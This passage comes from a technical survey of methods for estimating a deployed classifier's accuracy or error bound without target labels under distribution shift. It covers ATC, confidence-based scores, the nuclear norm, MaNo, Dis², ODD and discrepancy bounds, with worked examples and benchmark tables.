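ATC has the smallest errors throughout. But when the target contains new kinds of object within each class, it is off by almost 20 points, which is too much for most monitoring. For language, Garg and colleagues tested DistilBERT, which is small by current standards, so their results are limited evidence about much larger language models. On shifted Amazon reviews, ATC was off by 1.6 points and average confidence by 2.4.

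The simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues give the opposite ranking. After recalibration, average confidence was off by a mean of 1.3 points when the true boundary was straight, compared with 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. With the circular boundary, the figures were 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6. Most of the simulated classifiers stayed nearly calibrated under the shift, whereas the image networks did not. The better method therefore depends on how calibration changes on the target, which the operator can't measure without labels.

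### Chest X-rays

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a medical classifier, since a model that never reports a rare disease can be highly accurate. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends ATC and DoC to estimate all four cells of a two-class confusion matrix. It uses a separate ATC threshold, or a separate DoC correction, for positive and negative predictions to estimate how often each kind is right. For example, if a model calls 300 of 1,000 scans positive and an estimated 80% of these calls are right, it has found about 240 true cases. If an estimated 95% of the 700 negative calls are right, it has missed about 35. Its estimated recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 240/275, or 87%.

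Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three X-ray collections and tested each classifier on all three collections. Accuracy estimates were off by 0.7 points on average when the test images came from the training collection and by about 5 points when they came from another. Temperature scaling brought no conclusive improvement.

They also created two shifts of their own. In one, they added white bars to the images. The bars matched the label 80% of the time in training and less often in the test images. All the estimates fell along with true accuracy, but by less. In the other, they changed the share of patients with fluid around the lung from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. Every method became unreliable as the share moved away from 38%, as expected under label shift.

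### Matching predictions to known class shares

A ship-detecting radar must distinguish ships from wave echoes, which change with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these changes don't alter the class proportions, and uses those proportions to correct average confidence.

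Zang and colleagues estimate error by solving an optimal transport problem. They assign a label to every input in the batch, with a penalty of $1-p_y$ for giving an input label $y$. They find the assignment with the lowest average penalty among those whose labels have the same shares as in the training data, and that average is their error estimate. Without the constraint on label shares, each input would get its predicted class, and the average penalty would be one minus average confidence, which is the average-confidence estimate of error.

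Suppose a detector classifies 900 of 1,000 echoes as waves and 100 as ships, all with 95% confidence, but 30% of the training examples were ships. Average confidence implies an error of 5%. Matching the training proportion requires 300 ship labels, so 200 of the echoes classified as waves must be relabeled as ships. Each of these adds 0.95 to the expected number of errors instead of 0.05, which raises the estimated error to 23%.

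The error estimate can never be lower than the one from average confidence. Zang and colleagues say this explains why average confidence is too optimistic, but it only compares two estimates with each other. On an underconfident network, average confidence would still overstate the error. Another of their results is more useful because it does not depend on calibration. The error rate must be at least the difference between the predicted and true class shares. If 30% of the echoes are ships and the detector reports 10%, at least 20% of its predictions are wrong.

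The researchers trained each of eight detectors on one recording of the sea off Yantai, China, and tested it on 70 others. They averaged the estimation errors so that recordings with high and low error rates counted equally. With two classes, average confidence was off by 32.2 points and ATC by 27.1, mainly because both missed the worst failures. The transport estimate was off by 3.8 points, and by 2.2 when combined with a threshold chosen as in ATC. The improvement relies on the class shares staying roughly constant. If the share of ships among the echoes had fallen to 10%, the estimate of 23% in the example would be a false alarm.

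### Anchors in logit space

Confidence reduces all the logits to one number and treats every predicted class alike. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, estimate the chance of a correct prediction separately for different regions of logit space. They place several hundred or more reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the source data. Anchor $j$ has a location $a_j$, a positive or negative peak $p_j$ and a decay rate $v_j$. For an input with logits $z$, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

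$$P(\text{right}\mid z)=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,e^{-v_j^2\,d(z,a_j)^2}\Big),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability and $d$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Nearby anchors with positive peaks raise the probability and those with negative peaks lower it. Liu and colleagues fit the anchors to labelled source data and then average the probabilities over the target batch, which gives an accuracy. The method assumes that the network is right as often in each region of logit space as it was on the source.

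Because $d$ depends only on direction, logits of 3, 1 and 0 get the same estimate as logits of 30, 10 and 0. The method therefore ignores the overall size of the predicted margin, which other estimators use. But this also means that, for a ReLU network without biases, a change of brightness would affect neither the estimate nor the accuracy.

The results depend heavily on the type of shift. The table gives average absolute errors in percentage points. The transport column refers to an earlier version of the estimator that Zang and colleagues use.

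| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | Transport | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, re-collected | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Amazon reviews, other subgroup | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 13.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Office objects, other image source | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Research papers, later years | 9.1 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

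ATC estimates accuracy better on the mildest shifts and on corrupted images, while ALSA does better on larger domain shifts. An operator who chose ATC for its ImageNet results would have misestimated accuracy on the office objects by more than 40 points.

### Inputs far from the training data

Logits far from every anchor get a sum close to zero and so a probability of about 50%, which is unjustified when there are many classes. Liu and colleagues replace this probability with chance level, $1/K$ for $K$ classes (10% with ten classes), when the sum is too close to zero. But the sum can also be close to zero because strong positive and negative anchors nearby cancel out. The network would then be right about half the time, and the rule would be too pessimistic.

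An operator can also combine ATC or another estimator with a distance check that counts inputs far from the training data as errors. For example, the operator can compute each input's average distance to its 25 nearest training examples in the network's last hidden layer, and set a cutoff that 99% of held-out source inputs fall below. Every target input beyond the cutoff counts as an error, and the estimator predicts how many of the remaining inputs are misclassified. If 15% of a batch is beyond the cutoff and another 12% is within it but below ATC's confidence threshold, the estimated error is 27%.

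This check addresses confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which confidence alone would count as correct. It assumes that the network is wrong on every input far from the training data, which isn't always true. In the earlier example of a camera that triples all pixel values, the network's features triple too, so most inputs may lie beyond the cutoff even though no prediction has changed. The check also misses confident errors close to the training data, such as those on the untreated patients in the chest X-ray example. Kivimäki and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs separately to catch data outside the source's range, since no confidence-based estimator can be expected to handle it.

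### The nuclear norm

The remaining methods output a score and not an accuracy. The nuclear norm is based on the observation that a failing network often assigns most inputs to a few classes. Put the softmax probabilities of the $n$ target inputs into a matrix $P$ with one row per input and one column per class. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, divide it by its largest possible value:

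$$\text{score}=\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,K)\,n}} .$$

For ten classes and a large batch, the score behaves as follows:

- If the network is fully confident and predicts every class equally often, the score is 1.
- If it is fully confident but always predicts the same class, the score is 0.32.
- If it gives every class a probability of 10% on every input, the score is 0.1.

Average confidence would be 100% in both of the first two cases.

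The method assumes that a good classifier spreads its predictions over the classes, which is true only if the true labels are also spread out. A perfect, fully confident classifier scores only 0.59 on a batch where one of ten classes makes up 91% of the inputs and each of the others 1%. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by making some ImageNet classes rarer. The nuclear norm still worked when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one, but became less reliable below that. Fraud detection and screening for rare diseases are usually far more imbalanced than this. Average confidence and DoC remained closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance tested.

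### MaNo and the distance to the boundary

In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) propose another score and justify it with an argument about margins. A network's last layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $z_k=\omega_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden layer's feature vector and $\omega_k$ is the class's weight vector. The distance from $h$ to the plane where this logit is zero is $|z_k|/\|\omega_k\|$. They conclude that logits of large magnitude indicate inputs far from the decision boundaries.

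However, a network does not change its prediction where a logit is zero. It changes its prediction where the top two logits tie, and the distance to that boundary is

$$\frac{\hat m}{\|\omega_{(1)}-\omega_{(2)}\|},$$

where $\omega_{(1)}$ and $\omega_{(2)}$ are the weights of the top two classes. Logits of 10, 10 and 10 put an input far from all three zero planes but exactly on the boundary between the classes. The predicted margin is therefore the more relevant quantity.

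The argument then relies on low-density separation, the assumption that few inputs lie near the boundary between classes. If the boundary passes through a sparse region, inputs far from the boundary probably belong to the class on their side. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, where labelled and unlabelled inputs have the same distribution.

After the data shift, inputs can lie far from the boundary on the wrong side. Suppose the scores of two equally common classes cluster around −3 and +3, with the boundary at zero, and a new scanner moves the negative cluster to +3. Few inputs lie near the boundary before or after the change, and the predicted margins stay the same, but the error rate rises from almost zero to about 50%.

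To deal with this, Xie and colleagues write the network's logits as the true logits plus a bias, and assume that the bias is not too large and does not drastically change the ranking of the classes. This assumption excludes the example, but it comes close to assuming that the network still usually predicts the most probable class. Their argument is reasonable for shifts that push inputs towards the boundary, as blurring an image may do, but it gives no reason to trust the score when a shift carries inputs across the boundary.

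### How MaNo computes its score

MaNo first turns each input's logits into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax does this with $e^{z}$, which greatly magnifies errors in large logits. When the network is uncertain about the batch as a whole, MaNo therefore replaces $e^z$ with the first three terms of its Taylor series, $1+z+z^2/2$. For the skin lesion with logits 3, 1 and 0, the normalised values change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.71, 0.21 and 0.08.

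The replacement, $1+z+z^2/2$, rises again as $z$ falls below −1, so a logit of −5 gets the same weight as a logit of 3. If the keratosis in the example had a logit of −5 instead of 0, it would tie with melanoma for the highest normalised value, despite being by far the least likely class.

MaNo averages $-\ln p$ over all inputs and classes, then uses softmax if the result is above 5 and a truncated formula otherwise. With $K$ classes, this average is at least $\ln K$, which exceeds 5 when $K$ is 149 or more. MaNo therefore always uses softmax on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

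The score itself combines the normalised values $Q_{ik}$ for all inputs $i$ and classes $k$:

$$S=\Big(\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}^4\Big)^{1/4}.$$

With ten classes, $S$ is 0.56 if every prediction is fully confident and 0.1 if every prediction is uniform, so it is not an accuracy. Xie and colleagues prove that

$$S^4=\frac1K\left(1-12\,\bar H\right),$$

where $\bar H$ is the average Tsallis entropy of the rows, a measure of how evenly each prediction is spread over the classes. This is an exact identity and shows that the score measures the network's certainty. A link between certainty and accuracy still has to come from the assumptions about the boundary. Unlike the nuclear norm, the score is also unaffected if the network starts to predict one class for everything.

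### Comparing the scores

Researchers usually judge such scores by the $R^2$ of a straight line that relates the score to one network's accuracy on many shifted datasets. Xie and colleagues report these averages over three networks:

| Shift | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: CIFAR-10 corruptions | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Subpopulation: Entity-30 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
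| Natural: PACS (image styles) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Natural: Office-Home | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Natural: DomainNet | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

MaNo's advantage is largest on PACS, where it comes mostly from the normalisation. For ResNet18, one of the networks, replacing softmax with MaNo's own normalisation raised MaNo's $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.83. The same change raised the nuclear norm's $R^2$ from 0.61 to 0.85, slightly above MaNo's.

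Deng and colleagues later compared twelve scores on other networks, including large pretrained vision models such as ViT (a vision transformer) and ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network). The comparison included CLIP models, which learned from images paired with text and classified the test images without training on ImageNet labels.

| Network and shift | Average confidence | ATC | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
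|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, corrupted ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ConvNeXt, corrupted ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| CLIP with ViT, corrupted ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| CLIP with ConvNeXt, corrupted ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Three networks, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Confidence works well for both CLIP models but poorly for the ordinary ConvNeXt, so a modern or large network is not necessarily easier to monitor. The nuclear norm is the most consistent score here, but ATC did slightly better on ImageNet corruptions that simulate depth and camera movement, with an average $R^2$ of 0.985 against 0.975 for the nuclear norm.

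The two studies report different $R^2$ values for MaNo even on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (0.996 and 0.89). They used different networks, and each favours a score its own authors developed. An operator should therefore test a score on the deployed network before relying on published rankings.

### Turning a score into an accuracy

An operator can create labelled shifted datasets without labelling new images by corrupting labelled source images, since a blurred photograph of a dog keeps its label. The operator then computes the score and the true accuracy on each corrupted set and fits a line through the points. The line converts the score of an unlabelled batch into an estimated accuracy. This conversion assumes that real shifts lie on the same line as the artificial ones.

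As with the predictors of test accuracy, errors can be substantial even when $R^2$ is high. If accuracy across the shifted datasets has a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is 2.8 points at an $R^2$ of 0.98 and 6.6 points at 0.89. These figures apply to datasets like the ones used to fit the line.

There is some evidence that the lines also hold for other image shifts. Xie and colleagues fitted lines on corrupted ImageNet images and applied them to a re-collected version of ImageNet with ten new types of corruption. MaNo stayed close to its line, while average confidence followed a separate trend on the new data. Deng and colleagues found that the nuclear norm's line also predicted accuracy well on several uncorrupted real datasets, while ATC and DoC deviated from theirs on sketches and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions.

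Accuracy is harder to estimate on new subtypes. Garg and colleagues fitted a line for DoC using shifted images of familiar subtypes from Living-17, a set of animal classes, and applied it to subtypes the network had never seen. The line reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC, which needed no labels for shifted images, had an average error of 10.2 points.

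## Error bounds that allow for distribution shift

An operator who has to promise a maximum error rate needs an upper bound, because an estimate can be too low without any sign of it. The bound in the first section adds the share of low-margin target inputs to the rate of confident errors. Only the rate of confident errors requires an assumption.

### Covariate shift with a limited density ratio

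Under covariate shift, the chance that the classifier is wrong on a given input stays the same. Confident errors can become more frequent only if the inputs that cause them do. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the densities of the source and target inputs, and suppose that $p_T(x)/p_S(x)\le w$ everywhere, so that no input is more than $w$ times as common on the target. The rate of confident errors can then grow by a factor of at most $w$, which gives

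$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\le\;P_T[\hat m(x)<\theta]+w\,P_S[\hat y(x)\neq y\text{ and }\hat m(x)\ge\theta].$$

If 12% of target inputs have low margins, 1% of source examples are confident errors and $w$ is 5, the target error is at most 12% + 5 × 1% = 17%. Without margins, the operator would have to multiply the whole source error by 5, so a source error of 6% would give a bound of 30%.

The factor $w$ also multiplies sampling error. If the 1% comes from 100 confident errors among 10,000 holdout examples, the exact binomial upper limit at 95% confidence is 1.18%, and the bound rises to 17.9%. If it comes from 10 errors among 1,000 examples, the bound is more than 20%.

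An operator may know $w$ if the shift only changes the mix of a few recorded groups. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, give the example of a vehicle class that changes from half cars and half motorcycles to 10% cars and 90% motorcycles. Motorcycles become 1.8 times as common, so $w$ is 1.8 if the pictures within each group stay the same.

The density ratio $w$ is usually unknown, and it may be unbounded or infinite. If the source and target are normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 1, then $w(x) = e^{x-1/2}$, which is 12 at $x=3$, 90 at $x=5$ and has no maximum. If a new scanner produces images unlike any from the old one, the source density of those images is zero and $w$ is infinite. Cai and colleagues remark that the source rarely covers all the target inputs in practice. A sample cannot show how large $w$ gets, because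 a small region where $w$ is very high may contribute no source examples.

One way to keep the bound finite is to count every target input whose density ratio exceeds $w$ as an error. If a further 10% of the batch has high margins but a ratio above 5, the bound in the example becomes 27%. The operator still has to estimate the ratio, which is hard for images, and the bound holds only under covariate shift.

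### Discrepancy bounds and the joint error

In 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues replaced the density ratio with a quantity that is always finite. It measures how differently the classifiers in a fixed set behave on source and target inputs. The 2010 version is based on the largest change, from source to target, in how often two classifiers in the set disagree. Later versions require one of the two to be the classifier under study, which makes the bound tighter.

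Write $D_S(f)$ and $D_T(f)$ for the rates at which a classifier $f$ disagrees with the deployed one on source and target inputs. In the form given by Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, the bound is

$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S+\max_{f}\big[D_T(f)-D_S(f)\big]+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_f\big[\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\mathrm{err}_T(f)\big],$$

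where $f$ ranges over the chosen set. The maximum is the discrepancy, and $\lambda$ is the joint error, the smallest total error that any one classifier in the set achieves on the two distributions.

The proof uses the classifier $f^*$ that achieves the joint error. If the deployed classifier is wrong on a target input, then either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\mathrm{err}_T\le \mathrm{err}_T(f^*)+D_T(f^*)$. The target disagreement $D_T(f^*)$ exceeds the source disagreement $D_S(f^*)$ by at most the discrepancy. On the source, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $D_S(f^*)\le\mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{err}_S(f^*)$. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

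Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, at least in principle, but not $\lambda$. In the earlier example, where the labels of all the cat and dog images flip, the source and target inputs are the same, so the discrepancy is zero. A classifier with zero source error is then wrong on every target image. Any classifier that is right on a source image is wrong on the same target image, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the bound is 100%, which is the true target error. An operator who assumed that $\lambda$ was zero would report an error of 0%. For prediction sets, Han and colleagues recommend that operators state which relation between source and target they rely on before using a label-free method. For this bound, they would state that they assume $\lambda$ is small.

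The 2010 discrepancy is also usually too large to be useful. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, illustrate this with a linear classifier that separates circles from squares. If two other linear classifiers agree on every source point and disagree on every target point, the discrepancy reaches its maximum of 1 and the bound is vacuous. This can happen no matter how well the deployed classifier does, because it need not be one of those two.

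Many researchers have used these bounds to train networks rather than to monitor them. They train the hidden layers to represent source and target inputs similarly. Cai and colleagues point out that such training reduces the source error and the discrepancy but can leave $\lambda$ arbitrarily large.

### Margin disparity discrepancy

Yuchen Zhang and colleagues brought margins into this comparison in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation* (2019). Their margin disparity discrepancy replaces the count of disagreements with the ramp loss $\ell_\gamma$ from the margin bounds:

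$$\max_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell_\gamma\big(m_f(x,\hat y(x))\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}_S\big[\ell_\gamma\big(m_f(x,\hat y(x))\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here the margin $m_f(x,\hat y(x))$ is the logit that a second network $f$ gives to the class the deployed network predicts, minus $f$'s highest logit for any other class. Computing it requires no true labels.

Suppose that $\gamma$ is 4 and that a second network $f$ gives the deployed network's predictions a margin of 5 on every source input and 1 on every target input. The two networks never disagree, but the ramp loss is 0 on the source and 0.75 on the target, so the discrepancy is at least 0.75. The discrepancy can therefore increase when a second network gives the deployed network's predictions smaller margins on the target, even if the two networks still agree on every input. The deployed network's own margins on the target do not affect the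 bound, however large they are.

The ramp loss makes the discrepancy easier to maximise by gradient descent and easier to estimate from a finite sample. But training may stop short of the maximum, which makes the computed discrepancy too small. The bound still contains a joint error, now measured with the ramp loss, which is at least as large as before. Zhang and colleagues used the discrepancy to adapt networks to new data. An operator can approximate the discrepancy for a deployed network but cannot guarantee a bound on the network's error without knowing the joint error.

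### Dis²: one critic in place of the joint error

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², gives the operator a single number to report. It starts from an exact identity. Treat the true labelling $y^*$ as if it were another classifier. It disagrees with the deployed classifier exactly where that classifier is wrong, so

$$\mathrm{err}_T=\mathrm{err}_S+\big[D_T(y^*)-D_S(y^*)\big].$$

The bracket is just the rise in error, so the identity contains no new information. It does suggest a way to bound the rise: train a critic $f$ to agree with the deployed classifier on the source and disagree with it on the target, and assume that

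$$D_T(y^*)-D_S(y^*)\;\le\;D_T(f)-D_S(f).$$

Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that the critic is trained to disagree with the network as much as possible, whereas the true labels are not chosen to make a particular network fail. If even this critic cannot disagree much on the target without also disagreeing on the source, the network has low target error under every simple labelling that fits the source.

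Given the assumption, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\le\;\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S+\widehat D_T(f)-\widehat D_S(f)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where the hats mark rates measured on $n_S$ source examples and $n_T$ target inputs that the operator did not use to train the critic.

Suppose the source error is 8% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is 8% + (25% − 2%) + 2.7%, or about 34%. With only 68 target inputs, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the square-root term is about 18 points at 99% confidence, even with unlimited source data.

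### Training the critic

The critic is a linear classifier that takes as its input either the deployed network's logits or the features in its last hidden layer. The operator trains it as follows:

1. On source inputs, use the deployed network's predictions as labels and minimise the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so that the critic learns to agree.
2. On target inputs, minimise a disagreement loss. If the network predicts class $k$ and the critic's logits are $c_1,\dots,c_K$, this loss is $\ln(1+e^{u})/\ln 2$, where $u$ is $c_k$ minus the average of the critic's other logits.
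3. Repeat the training from several starting points and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out inputs.

For two classes, the quantity $u$ is the margin that the critic gives to the network's prediction. With more classes, $u$ uses the average score of the other classes instead of the score of the best rival. This keeps the loss convex, but Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimising the combined loss may then fail to maximise the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function.

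The discrepancy grows if the critic disagrees wherever target inputs are more common than source inputs. Marchant and colleagues analyse the combined loss without the constant $\ln 2$. With ten classes, this loss is lowest when the critic keeps agreeing until target inputs are 1.8 times as common as source inputs, so the critic misses disagreement that should have counted where the ratio is between 1 and 1.8. Marchant and colleagues designed a loss without this flaw, and it gave a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of the scenarios they tested. A larger discrepancy makes the assumption behind Dis² more likely to hold, but it also loosens the bound.

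### How often Dis² held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with natural and artificial shifts, using networks trained in several ways. They set $\delta$ to 1%. The table gives average differences in percentage points, with every method's output taken as a claim about the error rate. The last column covers networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, which the other columns exclude.

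| Method | Average difference from true error | Share at or above true error | Average shortfall when below it | Share at or above, indistinguishable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 | 2% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 | 2% |
| ATC, entropy | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Dis², hidden features | 28.1 | 100% | none | 100% |
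| Dis², logits | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 | 75% |
| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 | 42% |

An unbiased estimator would exceed the true error about half the time. ATC did so in only 30% of cases, so it usually underestimated the error. The Dis² bound with logits was almost always at or above the true error, but it was typically 15 points too high. Using hidden features gives the critic more ways to disagree, which makes the bound safer but much looser.

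The comparison is a little unfair to the estimators, which do not aim to be upper bounds. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore also added a constant to each estimator's output, chosen on the other datasets to cover 95% of shifts. ATC then matched Dis², with an average difference of 15.0 points, and covered 94% of shifts. On the shifts it did not cover, it was too low by almost nine points on average. An operator who cares mainly about typical accuracy could reasonably use the adjusted ATC, but Dis² is the better choice if a large underestimate would be harmful.

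### When the critic misses the errors

Dis² is less reliable on networks trained to make source and target look alike. With logits, the bound held in only 75% of such cases. The reason is that a critic can serve as a detector of target inputs, labeling an input "target" if the critic disagrees with the network and "source" if it agrees. If the critic has a discrepancy of 23 points, this detector is right 61.5% of the time on an even mix of the two. Training that prevents any detector from doing well therefore prevents any critic from finding a large discrepancy, whether or not the network is accurate.

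Ordinary networks can have the same problem if their features omit something important. Suppose the chest X-ray network's features capture the chest tube but not the fluid, so untreated patients have the same features as healthy ones. If untreated patients rise from 2% to 20% of the inputs, replacing healthy patients, the features keep the same distribution and no critic can find a discrepancy. But the network misses every added patient, so its error rises by up to 18 percentage points. The bound also fails if the labels change while the inputs stay the same.

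An operator can compute Dis² from the logits, a labelled source holdout and an unlabelled batch, but cannot check the assumption without target labels. With labels, the check is simple because the assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. Rosenfeld and Garg checked shifts with at least 500 target examples and could prove the assumption almost beyond doubt for 55.7% of them when the critic used hidden features and 25.7% when it used logits. The remaining shifts did not disprove it. The check comes too late for the current batch, but an operator could run it on past batches once their labels arrive.

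The critic's training also provides a rough, label-free warning sign that the bound may be inaccurate. When Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic too few features, its agreement with the network on the source rose slowly and unevenly during training. A score based on this pattern was roughly related to how far the bound lay above or below the true error.

### The overlap-aware variant

Where source and target inputs overlap, Dis² trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with the network on similar inputs. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. Their method trains another classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs and multiplies each target input's disagreement loss by the probability that the input comes from the target. This weight is about one half for an input that is equally common in both and close to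 1 for an input unlike anything in the source.

With critics that used logits on ordinary networks, ODD's bound differed from the true error by 11.9 points on average, compared with 15.3 for Dis². But it held in only 93.4% of cases, compared with 98.9% for Dis², although $\delta$ was 1%. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap, which makes the critic agree too much. When ODD's bound was too low, it missed by 2.9 points on average, which is still much better than the estimators.

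ODD makes one more assumption than Dis², which is that the network's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of all target inputs than of all source inputs. Mishra and Liu support this assumption with simulations, but it can fail when difficult inputs become more common. In the first section's example, both distributions contain untreated patients, but these patients become ten times as common on the target, so confident errors on them rise from 0.6% of inputs to 6%. The weights reduce this risk because an input ten times as common on the target gets a weight of about 0.91, which leaves the critic fairly free to disagree with the network on it.

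Mishra and Liu also derive a version of the bound for when the labelling itself changes. This version adds the joint error $\lambda$, which they set to zero because computing it would require target labels.

### Robust margins and expansion

Another kind of guarantee relies on how inputs of the same class are connected. Colin Wei and colleagues introduced its central assumption, called expansion, in 2021, and Cai and colleagues used it to handle shift. Cai and colleagues divide the inputs into groups, such as breeds of dog, each containing source and target inputs from a single class. Expansion means that adding the close neighbours within a group to any portion of it, up to half, produces a set at least $c$ times as large as the portion. With $c=1.5$, a portion containing 10% of the group has close neighbours that make up at least another 5%.

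The theorem concerns a new classifier, trained with the help of a "teacher" that learned from source labels. Among all classifiers whose predictions change under small changes to the input on at most a share $\mu$ of inputs, the procedure selects the one that agrees best with the teacher on the source. Its target error satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\le\;\max\left(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\right)\frac{8\,w\,\mu}{a}.$$

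Here $w$ is the most that any group's share can grow, and $a$ is the teacher's advantage, meaning that in every source group the teacher predicts the right class more often than any one wrong class by at least $a$. The true labelling must also be stable on all but a share $\mu$ of inputs.

Suppose the new classifier mislabels a small portion of a group. By expansion, many inputs outside this portion lie close to it, and a small change to one of these inputs could change its predicted label. The limit $\mu$ allows few such inputs, so the portion must be tiny. If the classifier mislabels most of a group, it disagrees with the teacher on much of the group's source part. Choosing the classifier that best fits the teacher therefore limits how many groups it can mislabel this way.

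With $c=1.5$, $w=2$ and $a=0.8$, the bound is 10% if $\mu$ is 0.1% and a vacuous 100% if $\mu$ is 1%. The guarantee is therefore useful only if very few inputs lie near a boundary. This condition is a form of low-density separation, and it has to hold across source and target together.

Margins are used to estimate stability from a finite sample. The robust margin of an input is the smallest margin its predicted class has under any permitted small change to the input. For deep networks, Wei and colleagues use an all-layer margin, which is the size of the smallest combined change to the activations in all layers that would alter the prediction. As in an ordinary margin bound, a complexity term is added to the count of inputs with small robust margins. That term adds up the layers' weight norms instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't grow exponentially with depth. The estimate doesn't need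 target labels, because the margin is relative to the predicted class.

The theorem does not cover a network that someone else has already trained and deployed. An operator could train a new classifier by this procedure and add its error bound to the rate at which the two disagree on the target, much as Bazinet and colleagues did with a surrogate on the source. But finding the worst small change to each input is difficult, and the operator would need labels to confirm that each target group is next to the right source group. In the earlier example of a scanner that shifts the negative cases, half of the predictions may be wrong even if no small change to the inputs would alter any of them.

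### Margins between classes in feature space

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, use "margin" to mean the distance between classes, not a gap between logits. They assume that inputs with different best labels are at least a distance $\rho$ apart, and they classify each target input by its nearest source examples. This can work even when source and target inputs do not overlap in their original form and the density ratio is infinite, if the two can be mapped to features in which they lie close together.

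Suitable features must satisfy three conditions:

- They keep all the information needed to classify source inputs, and the classes remain separated. Labelled source data can test this.
- Every target input lies within less than half the margin $\rho$ of some source input. Unlabelled target data can test this.
- Source and target inputs closer than half the margin have the same best label. Only target labels can test this.

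Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data suffice if every candidate set of features that passes the first two tests also meets the third condition. If even one candidate passes the tests but fails the third condition, then for any learning method, some labelling of the target is consistent with all the available data but makes the method fail. In their example, the source classes separate equally well along the horizontal and vertical axes, and target points lie close to source points along both. The two axes imply different labels for the target, and we could not tell which labels are right, even with more unlabelled points.

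An operator could estimate $\rho$ as the smallest distance between source examples of different classes, then count the target inputs that lie too far from every source example. This estimate tends to be too high, because a finite sample may miss the closest pair, but one mislabelled example can reduce it to almost zero. The theorems also guarantee near-optimal accuracy only for sufficiently large samples and don't specify how large the unlabelled batch must be, so an operator can't use them to calculate an error figure for a batch of 10,000.

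### Bounds estimated by optimal transport

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, match source inputs with nearby target inputs, then measure how far apart the matched inputs are and how much their labels differ. Some older bounds compare $P(y\mid x)$ on the source and target at the same $x$, which is undefined where the source has no inputs. Comparing labels across matched pairs avoids this problem.

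Their theorem requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not apply directly to the error rate. Using the ramp loss at margin $\gamma$ gives

$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[\ell_\gamma(m(x,y))\big]+\frac{2L}{\gamma}\,W+q,$$

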